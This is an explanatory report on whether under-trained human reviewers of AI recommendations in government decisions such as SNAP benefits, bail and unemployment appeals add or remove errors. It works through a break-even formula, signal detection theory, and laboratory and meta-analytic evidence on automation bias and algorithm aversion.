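# Whether under-trained human reviewers of AI recommendations can degrade automated government decisions

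## How human reviewers fit into automated government decisions

Government agencies in many countries use software to help decide who receives a welfare payment, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, which families a child-protection office investigates, and whether a person is who they claim to be. Some of this software applies fixed rules, some produces a statistical risk score, and some uses large language models to read documents and draft rulings. Agencies often treat the output as an AI recommendation, which takes effect only after an official, called the reviewer, has had the chance to accept, change or reject it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

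Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for a human reviewer. Their hope is that software will supply accuracy and consistency while a human catches its mistakes and attends to individual circumstances. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do this job. That ability is most doubtful in under-trained reviewers, who lack enough knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the system, or practice at the task to judge the recommendation. They may let the software's errors through or replace right answers with wrong ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

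### One claim, from application to appeal

In a hypothetical case, Ruth lives with two children and applies for a monthly food benefit. A household of three qualifies if it earns less than $2,500 a month. Ruth uploads a pay stub for $900, and a caseworker interviews her. The stub covers two weeks, so her income is about $1,950 a month (26 payments of $900, divided by 12). The software treats the stub as weekly, calculates her income as $3,900 a month, and recommends denial.

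The reviewer's screen shows the household size, the computed income, the recommendation and a short reason, "income above limit". It links to the scanned pay stub, but nothing marks the $3,900 as doubtful. The reviewer can accept the denial, correct the income and rerun the calculation, call Ruth, or return the file to the caseworker. A reviewer who knows to check the pay period would find the mistake by opening the stub, but couldn't find it from the summary alone.

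In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, some states have an experienced worker check a caseworker's decision before any money goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites one state where this check took under five minutes per case when the worker looked only at income, and about seven and a half minutes when it covered more of the file. Even a longer check would miss some errors. If an applicant never mentioned a second job, neither the software nor a reviewer reading the same documents would have any sign of it. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of AI-assisted review, the AI can catch a wage that a caseworker mistyped from a pay stub, but not income that the applicant left out.

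If the reviewer accepts the recommendation, the agency sends Ruth a denial notice, and the reviewer hears nothing more about the case unless Ruth appeals. On appeal, a hearing officer will see more evidence than the reviewer did, because Ruth can explain that her employer pays her every two weeks and bring older pay stubs to prove it. The officer can then reverse the denial.

Agencies can also use AI at the appeal stage. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the state's employment agency prepared a Google-run tool that reads the record of an appeal hearing, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling in about five minutes. The referee, the state employee who decides the appeal, must review and sign off on the ruling, which adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours.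 In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said it had fixed these faults. To notice that the tool had missed a document, a referee would have to go back to the file, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

### Every case, flagged cases, or appeals

In the system that handled Ruth's claim, a person approves every case. Georgia does the same for some SNAP renewals. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) describes how a software robot there fills in the renewal, compares it with existing records and flags mismatches, after which a state worker reviews the case and renews the benefit. In Illinois, a robot processes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed, and creates a task for a worker only if the report is incomplete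 or shows a change. Texas has automated one kind of adverse decision. When two government databases list the sole member of a household as dead, a robot updates the case and triggers the notice. A person wrongly listed as dead in both databases would have to contest the decision.

The form of review determines which errors a human has a chance to catch. When staff must approve every case, every error comes before a reviewer, but among a great many correct cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that people grow less vigilant when failures are rare. Checking only flagged cases leaves more time for each one but misses whatever the software does not flag. Ruth's file might well be missed, since a misread pay period need not conflict with anything else in the record. In his main simulation, Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80 percent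 of the errors it could in principle detect, and that one flag in five is false. Under these assumptions, which are not measurements, a fifth of the detectable errors would never reach a reviewer as a flag, however skilled the reviewer was.

In appeals, claimants flag the cases for review. Those who are overpaid have little reason to complain, and those wrongly denied may not know how. Agencies can also check a sample of decisions after they are made. The EDPS points out that these checks come too late for the people whose decisions are sampled and do nothing for those whose decisions are not, although they can reveal a fault that affects many cases.

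### What a reviewer can lack

Three different people could have approved Ruth's denial for three different reasons.

A newly hired reviewer might not know the subject well enough to see that the length of the pay period matters, or to convert two weeks' pay into a monthly figure. A caseworker with ten years' experience could do the conversion in her head but not know that this software confuses pay periods, so she spends her five minutes on the lease. Long experience of benefits work does not teach her the system's weaknesses. A third reviewer knows both things but has forty files to clear before noon, or needs a supervisor's signature for every override. A training course would not give this reviewer more time or authority.

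Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used software to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help each received. Client advisors had the formal power to change the category. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A low override rate in such an office does not show how much difference better training would have made.

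### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the checks that would have shown it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to people missing signs of an error or believing the machine's judgment is better than their own. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI-generated classifications. When the AI's classification was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

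Frequent agreement with software is weak evidence of automation bias. The EDPS notes that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. Good reviewers would also agree that often if the recommendations were nearly always right. Detecting the bias requires cases in which someone knows that the software was wrong.

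Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, which means rejecting machine output that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the military academy at West Point and found that they rejected correct advice at rates of 45.1 percent and 44.4 percent respectively. Both groups did this significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study calls the behaviour "algorithm aversion", but participants had no button for dismissing a recommendation, so some of those answers may reflect plain error more than distrust of the machine. For a government office the practical effect is the same, because in either case correct advice does not lead to a correct answer. A manager who worries only about rubber-stamping will miss these errors.

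### What counts as an accurate decision

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, meaning that they follow from applying the rules correctly to the true facts. An agency seldom has a list of right decisions to compare with its own. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that an agency with such a list would not need the software. Agencies approximate the list by examining some cases more intensively, checking later how decisions turned out, or counting the results of appeals.

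SNAP, the US food assistance program, has one of the more thorough methods for estimating payment errors. Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of households that receive the benefit, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. These reviews produce a payment error rate, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of all benefits issued. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 percent.

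Ruth's case would not appear in that figure, because auditors sampled only recipients and she received nothing. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, lists application denials among the rate's exclusions. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, notes that a state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero. A separate federal measure covers refusals. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 17 percent of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits in fiscal year 2023 were inaccurate. The better-known figure from the same audit, 44.5 percent, also counts late or unclear notices and faulty procedure. FRAC treats the following year's figure, 43.81 percent, as if it counted only wrongful refusals, which considerably overstates the problem.

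The same gap is harder to deal with in bail decisions. A court can observe whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so nobody can directly assess whether a decision to detain was correct.

Nevada's contract required a 90 percent success rate for the appeals tool, meaning that state workers had to judge its ruling correct nine times out of ten. This test measures agreement with staff, and the same staff would later review the tool. In some appeals, the facts are clear but experienced referees would interpret the rule differently, so a disagreement between the tool and a worker does not show which of them erred.

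Even a perfect count of errors would not distinguish wrongful payments from wrongful denials. A wrongful denial can leave a family short of food for months, while the treasury may recover money it paid by mistake. The agency may also have a financial incentive to avoid one kind of error more than the other. Under a 2025 federal law, states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more must start paying 5 to 15 percent of SNAP benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027, and FRAC argues that no comparable reward or penalty now protects access. A reviewer who denies every doubtful claim could therefore lower the state's official error rate. An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups. Cofone and Strandburg describe a system that is wrong in 10 percent of cases overall, yet right 97 percent of the time for one group and 65 percent for another.

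### Compared with the official, and compared with the software

Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims and a later audit establishes the right answer to each. Officials alone would have decided 820 correctly, and the software alone would have decided 900 correctly. The agency instead had human reviewers check the software's recommendations. They corrected 30 of its 100 wrong recommendations but overturned 60 of its 900 right ones, leaving 870 correct decisions.

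The reviewed process made 50 more correct decisions than the unaided official and 30 fewer than the software alone. An agency deciding whether to introduce the software needs the comparison with its officials. To find out whether its reviewers improve the output, it needs the comparison with the software, which a report that "staff using AI became more accurate" does not include. If the reviewed process does worse than the software alone, the review is reducing accuracy, but that does not by itself justify removing the reviewers, since a person may be there to hear individual circumstances or because the law requires one.

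The invented numbers match a common pattern in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second comparison is with the AI alone only where the AI was the stronger of the two, as it usually was in decision tasks. The second estimate rests on 171 measured effects, against 1,955 for the first, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between studies, and the tasks included creative work that has little in common with assessing a benefits claim, so neither average predicts the result in a particular office.

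The benefit of combining a human with AI seems to depend a good deal on which is better at the task. In the 2026 data, people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review of mostly older systems, compared combinations with the better of the human or AI working alone. It found losses when the AI was better and gains when the human was. These are correlations across experiments that differed in many other ways, but they suggest that as an agency's software improves, its reviewed decisions will more easily beat those of its unaided officials but be less likely to match those of the software alone.

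## When review removes errors and when it adds them

In the hypothetical agency above, the reviewers corrected 30 percent of the software's wrong recommendations and wrongly overturned less than 7 percent of its right ones, yet accuracy fell. Right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones nine to one, so the reviewers added more errors than they removed.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the software's accuracy. The correction rate, *d*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer turns into right decisions. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer turns into wrong decisions. After review, the right decisions consist of the right recommendations that the reviewer left alone and the wrong ones that the reviewer put right:

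final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Subtracting *a* gives the change that the reviewer makes, (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*, which is errors removed minus errors added. Review therefore beats the software alone only if

*d* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for each wrong one, which rises steeply as software improves. The table shows the results for one reviewer, who corrects 40 percent of errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of correct recommendations, over 10,000 cases with three different systems.

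| Software accuracy | Ratio *d*/*f* needed | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 800 | 400 | 84% |
| 95% | 19 | 200 | 475 | 92.25% |
| 99% | 99 | 40 | 495 | 94.45% |

This reviewer's ratio is 8 in every row, which is enough to improve on software that is right less than about 89 percent of the time. When the software is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who spoils one right recommendation in twenty would have to correct 95 percent of the errors to break even. An error counts toward *d* only if the reviewer replaces it with the right answer, so a reviewer who notices a wrong income figure and enters another wrong figure adds nothing to *d*.

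These losses are measured against the software alone, and 92.25 percent could still be far better than unaided officials would have managed.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, showed that human review improves accuracy only when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. They also showed that a reviewer whose override rate is more than twice the software's error rate always lowers accuracy. If the software is 95 percent accurate, that means overriding more than one case in ten. An agency can apply this test without knowing which overrides were right, provided it has a fair estimate of the software's accuracy.

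The ratio form appears in research on language models that revise answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits accuracy in the same way for models correcting themselves. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states the inequality exactly and credits parallel work by Liu and Meng. In one of Reitich's tests, a model was given another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent.

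Human review improves accuracy only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. In one condition of *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 29.1 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations and 16.2 percent of its right ones. Because the AI was right about twice as often as it was wrong, participants had to override wrong recommendations at more than twice the rate of right ones to improve on it. They did so at only 1.8 times the rate, and their accuracy was 65.5 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for the AI alone.

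### Reviewers who approve everything, and reviewers who guess

A reviewer who approves everything corrects none of the software's errors and overrides none of its correct recommendations, so the final decisions are exactly as accurate as the software's recommendations. The agency still pays about $33,000 for every 10,000 approvals, assuming five minutes a case and $40 an hour, the figures Chohlas-Wood uses for checking a flag.

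Under-trained reviewers also create an appearance of control. The EDPS warns that both agencies and the people affected may assume that an operator will catch any errors. It cites the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement, and advises agencies whose staff lean heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran by itself. An agency that relies on the reviewer's sign-off may not build the other checks it would want for a fully automatic system.

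If software is right in 95 percent of cases, a reviewer who overrides 5 percent of its recommendations at random does worse than one who accepts them all. In 10,000 cases, the random overrides correct 25 errors and reverse 475 right decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues proved that a reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones never beats better-than-chance software on average. In a small pilot, though, such a reviewer can beat the software by luck, which an agency could easily mistake for skill. They calculate that if software is right in 60 of 100 cases and the reviewer blindly accepts 95 recommendations and overrides 5, the reviewer has about a 31 percent chance of finishing ahead of the software.

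### How much evidence an override needs

When software is right 95 percent of the time, the odds that its recommendation in a single file is correct are 19 to 1 before anyone opens the file. If overriding a correct recommendation is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a reviewer should override only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. In Ruth's case, a pay stub that covers two weeks easily meets that standard because her income was computed as if the pay were weekly, but an income that merely looks high for a parent of two does not.

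This rule comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people overseeing AI, with the software's errors as the signal. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer wants before overriding. An override rate alone mixes the two. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, list gaps in training among the things that impair a person's ability to detect the relevant cues. Such gaps would lower sensitivity, which a change of criterion cannot restore.

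The reviewer in the table shows how much the distinction matters. If the strength of the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong, as the standard version of the theory assumes, then a correction rate of 40 percent and a false override rate of 5 percent put the curves about 1.4 standard deviations apart. When the software is right 80 percent of the time, this reviewer's criterion is almost ideal, and no other would get more than one or two extra decisions right in 10,000. When the software is right 95 percent of the time, the best criterion is far stricter. With it, the reviewer would correct about 39 errors and spoil about 23 right decisions, a gain of 16 in 10,000. Telling this reviewer to be more careful about overriding would therefore stop review from doing net harm, but review would bring almost no benefit for its cost.

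Habits that worked well with an older system can therefore do harm after an upgrade, unless reviewers adjust. Some evidence suggests that people do adjust when what they are looking for becomes rare, though not entirely for the better. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent raised misses from 7 to 30 percent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that false alarms fall when targets are rare, so better software might lower both *d* and *f*, and the ratio could move either way. But searchers also look at fewer objects when targets are rare, which suggests that they search less thoroughly as well as demanding more evidence before they report a target. These are visual tasks, such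 as screening baggage, and the effect may be smaller or larger for someone reading a benefits file.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) finds that a suggested answer changes how much evidence an analyst regards as sufficient, and therefore the kind of errors the analyst makes. People also don't reliably set a good threshold for accepting advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) fitted a signal-detection model to data from 10 earlier studies. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and unaided people 51 percent, yet people who saw the AI's advice still rejected too much of it. They could have done better by accepting more advice, even without getting better at judging it.

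### When errors have unequal costs

A wrongful denial may matter more than a wrongful payment. If *V* is the value of correcting one of the software's errors and *L* is the loss from spoiling one of its right decisions, the condition becomes

*d* / *f* > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (*L* / *V*)

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the matching rule for a single item, in which the evidence needed equals the odds that the output is right multiplied by a ratio of costs and benefits.

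Suppose an agency regards a wrongful denial as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, and uses the 95 percent system. If the reviewer's 200 corrections all reverse wrongful denials and the 475 spoiled decisions all become wrongful payments, the review prevents 1,000 units of harm and causes 475, where one unit is the harm of a wrongful payment. If the corrections all reverse wrongful payments and the spoiled decisions all become wrongful denials, it prevents 200 units and causes 2,375. Accuracy after review is 92.25 percent in both cases.

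The time spent on review also counts against it. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) worked with software that judges whether a river is too warm for salmon. As an illustration, they assigned a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the expert never errs, review is worthwhile when the chance of a software error exceeds 1 percent on a day the software calls safe, or 33 percent on a day it calls too warm. A benefits agency could likewise set different thresholds for reviewing approvals and denials.

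### When reviewers see only flagged cases

If only some cases go to a reviewer, *a* in the condition becomes the software's accuracy on those cases. Suppose the 95 percent system flags 1,000 of its 10,000 recommendations, and 400 of the flagged ones are wrong. The reviewer from the table corrects 160 errors and makes 30 right decisions wrong, so overall accuracy rises to 96.3 percent. The same reviewer made the results worse when checking every case. The 100 errors outside the flagged group go through unreviewed.

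Yu and colleagues proved that sending a fixed set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on that set. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives a real example, in which an AI and human raters judged whether statements were factual. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and the human raters 75.1 percent. But on the items where the AI's confidence was low, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the humans 71.3 percent. Using human ratings for those items alone raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. This gain depended on the confidence score identifying cases where humans were more accurate. Agencies have several ways of choosing cases for review.

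Models used to plan such reviews sometimes leave out the reviewer's mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes that reviewers are always correct, in order to isolate the effects of the review budget and the choice of threshold. The assumption is reasonable for that purpose, but it means that more review can never reduce accuracy. Yu and colleagues show that the best policy can depend on this assumption. When they applied their system to ten unfamiliar river stations, it sent every case to review, and this was the cheapest policy at eight of them only if review was perfect and unlimited.

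### When reviewer and software make the same mistakes

Many of the software's errors come from confusing or incomplete files, which are also hard for people. A person who decides 80 percent of claims correctly when working alone may therefore correct fewer than 80 percent of the software's errors.

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person, working without the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Automation bias cannot explain this result, because the second person had not seen the AI's answer.

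In the formula, shared errors reduce *d*. If a reviewer cannot see a share *s* of the software's errors, and corrects a share *d*\* of the rest, then *d* = (1 − *s*)*d*\*. In the 80 percent system, the reviewer corrected 800 errors and spoiled 400 right decisions. If half of the errors come from facts missing from the file, such as an undisclosed second job, the same reviewer corrects only 400, and review has no net benefit. Training in how to read the file would not help the reviewer find those errors, but a phone call to the applicant might.

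### A simulation of food-stamp review

Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 simulation models the review of AI flags in SNAP using federal audit records. It estimates how many of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that start with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more could get below that level.

Besides the earlier assumptions about flags, Chohlas-Wood supposes that a reviewer has an 80 percent chance of correcting each real error flagged, independent of the others. A combined version adds ordinary checks of unflagged cases, starting with the ones a statistical model rates as riskiest. Each check covers one part of a file, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50 percent chance of correcting whatever is wrong there. He then varies the reviewers' success rate on flagged errors while holding the rest fixed.

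| Share of real flagged errors corrected | Jurisdictions below 6%, AI flags only | Jurisdictions below 6%, combined review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

The results change less than one might expect because many jurisdictions have some margin. Combined review is more vulnerable to a reviewer failing to confirm a correct flag than to the AI missing an error, because an unflagged case can still get an ordinary check, while a flagged case gets no further search.

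The simulation assumes a level of reviewer skill and involved no real reviewers. The lowest success rate with flags that Chohlas-Wood tried is 60 percent, and an under-trained reviewer could do worse. The simulated reviewer also cannot spoil a correct benefit, because they always dismiss a false flag after spending five minutes on it. This makes *f* zero, so review can only help in the simulation.

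How much this omission matters depends on the share of flags that mark real errors. If four in five do, as in the main simulation, a reviewer who corrects 80 percent of real errors and wrongly acts on 20 percent of false flags would fix 64 errors and create 4 per 100 flags. If only one in ten did, the same reviewer would fix 8 and create 18. He did not vary this share separately. The omission may matter more in the ordinary checks of unflagged cases, where reviewers search through many files that are already correct.

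## Laboratory experiments on following and rejecting algorithmic advice

Laboratory experiments let researchers measure how often reviewers correct errors, which Chohlas-Wood had to assume. Researchers choose cases whose right answers they know, randomly select which participants see an algorithm's advice, and compare the mistakes of those who saw it with the mistakes of those who didn't. Because the selection is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the advice and not from some participants' preference for using software.

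### Lay people with bail risk scores

In June 2018, Green and Chen tested how people use a risk score like those that courts across the United States were adopting to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss trial (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019). They built the score themselves and recruited 554 lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percent, the chance that each defendant would be arrested or miss court if released. The score was also shown to 304 of the participants.

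All the defendants had been released, so Green and Chen knew whether each had committed a violation. They scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 for none) and subtracting the result from 1. An estimate of 30 percent earned 0.91 if the defendant committed no violation and 0.51 otherwise, while an estimate of 50 percent always earned 0.75. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second experiment, in which Green and Chen gave new participants either bail cases or loan applications. The table shows the average scores.

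| Task | People alone | People shown the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, first experiment | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Bail, second experiment | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| Loans, second experiment | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

In every experiment, people made better predictions with the risk score than without it, but still did worse than the score alone. In the first experiment, people without the score rated 17.7 percent of the defendants who went on to comply as likely violators, compared with 14.8 percent for people with the score and 10.1 percent for the score alone. Only 23.7 percent of those who saw the score outperformed it over their 25 cases.

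The differences look small partly because the marking scheme gives high marks even to crude guesses. In the second experiment, 32.3 percent of the defendants violated the terms of their release and 26 percent of the borrowers defaulted. Someone who ignored every profile and answered 30 percent each time would have averaged 0.781 on bail and 0.806 on loans, slightly more than the participants who read the profiles and saw the algorithm's risk score.

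Participants had little to add to the score because the bail profiles contained only the five facts it used, such as age and previous arrests, plus race and gender. A participant who raised an estimate because of a long record was usually counting the record twice. The result is good evidence that untrained people reweigh the same facts badly, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who have a document that the software misread.

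### Telling good advice from bad

Reviewers need to rely on software less when it is wrong. Green and Chen tested whether people do this by comparing how far the score moved each estimate with how accurate the score was for that case. They ran ten tests, presenting the score in five ways in both the bail and the loan setting. Reliance rose with the score's accuracy in one test, fell in three and showed no clear relationship in six. Participants could not judge the score's overall accuracy either. Each of them saw a different set of 40 predictions, so the score was more accurate for some participants than for others. Participants for whom it was more accurate did not rate it as more accurate in any of the ten tests, and in three they rated it as less accurate.

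This was a hard test, because the outcome of a single case is partly luck. A score of 20 percent may be right for a defendant who then misses court, yet it still counts as a poor prediction, and no reviewer could have known in advance to distrust it. A reviewer could catch a misread pay stub, by contrast, because the evidence is in the file. Luck is a weaker explanation for the findings on confidence. In the first experiment, the people most confident in their own predictions tended to make worse ones, so an agency could not safely let its most confident reviewers override the algorithm most often.

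### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following a recommendation when it fits what the reviewer already believes and ignoring it otherwise. It can shift errors onto particular groups without changing the overall override rate.

In Green and Chen's first bail experiment, participants responded differently to the risk score depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without it, seeing it moved estimates 68 percent of the way toward the score for black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups. Participants also estimated a higher risk than the score in 30 percent of cases with a black defendant and 22 percent with a white one. Race did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other factors, such as prior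 arrests and the type of offence. Much of the gap could therefore come from double-counting criminal records, which differ between the groups on average, though the effect on defendants would be the same.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work on selective reliance is cited by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran a more direct test. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. They found no automation bias, but the result does not show that participants checked the advice properly, because they could have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much.

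In their second experiment, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This suggests that the bias comes from how people take advice generally, and that replacing a human adviser with software would not create or remove it.

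Selective adherence did not appear when the experiment was repeated with 1,345 civil servants. Their professional training may explain the difference, but so may the timing. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, and the scandal may have made civil servants unusually careful about a low rating for a minority teacher. Because both the participants and the timing had changed, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

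### Professionals given discriminatory recommendations

Gaudeul and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people, chose whom to "hire" or "lend to", and earned money according to how the person they picked had performed.

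A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no visible effect on participants' reliance on the generic AI, which they followed as readily as the fair one. They did not follow either very readily. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and on average they earned no more with AI than without. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

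Yet the AI's bias still affected the decisions. Professionals working alone had favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, while those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. So a group of reviewers can reject much of an AI's advice, become no more accurate and still pass on its bias. An agency that looked only at the override rate would think the review was independent.

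Participants whose pay depended on picking the better performer had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory but more accurate than the fair AI in the researchers' own checks (about 91 percent against 84.5 percent for hiring). This complicates the usual reading of the experiment, that overseers failed to stop a bad system. The evidence that participants followed advice selectively is also weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. In the main analysis, the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices to the same extent with either AI as with none, yet the conclusion describes them overriding the fair AI to suit their own preferences and following the generic AI more when it agreed with them.

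### What 106 experiments have in common

Any one of these results could depend on the task used. For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that measured how well people performed alone, AI performed alone and the two performed together. These papers contained 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 370 results. The researchers expressed each result in standard deviations to put accuracy, error counts and quality ratings on one scale, then averaged the results with a model that allows for several coming from the same experiment.

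People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95 percent confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, the tasks most like approving or denying a claim.

The results depended on whether the AI or people performed better alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below it, and when people were better, the combination scored 0.46 above them. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these figures mostly describe something like review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the software. One set of experiments in their data illustrates this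 by changing the task while keeping the interface, the participant pool and the AI's 73 percent accuracy the same.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To raise accuracy on birds from the AI's 73 percent to 90 percent, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors, and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. On hotel reviews, where accuracy fell four points, they must have changed at least 5 percent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. A reviewer who knows the subject better than the software does can improve on its accuracy considerably. The bird result is therefore an exception to Green's reading of the wider research, which is that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions that policies give them.

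Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, which would inflate the 0.64 estimate. They found no such signs for the 0.23 shortfall. Almost all of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular office. Results did not differ significantly between experts and lay people, but the two groups also did different tasks, so experiments that vary training directly are a better guide to its effect.

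The same researchers' 2026 analysis of generative AI found a larger shortfall, 0.35, but it covered different tasks and newer systems, so the difference does not show that people are getting worse at using AI. Other recent work tested combining human and AI judgments without either reviewing the other. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, pooled diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than those from either medical professionals or AI systems alone, across more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. People and AI made different kinds of error, which partly cancelled out. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may judge the case less independently.

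### Professionals with much stronger models

Most of the pooled experiments used only moderately good software. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) examined what happens as the AI improves. In this trial at Yale, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, such as writing an analysis or evaluating a vendor contract. Merali randomly assigned each person to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals in the same field graded the work out of 7.

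On the analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged a grade of 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also had the models do the same tasks by themselves. The models' grades rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, and the best model averaged above 6, but people using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had.

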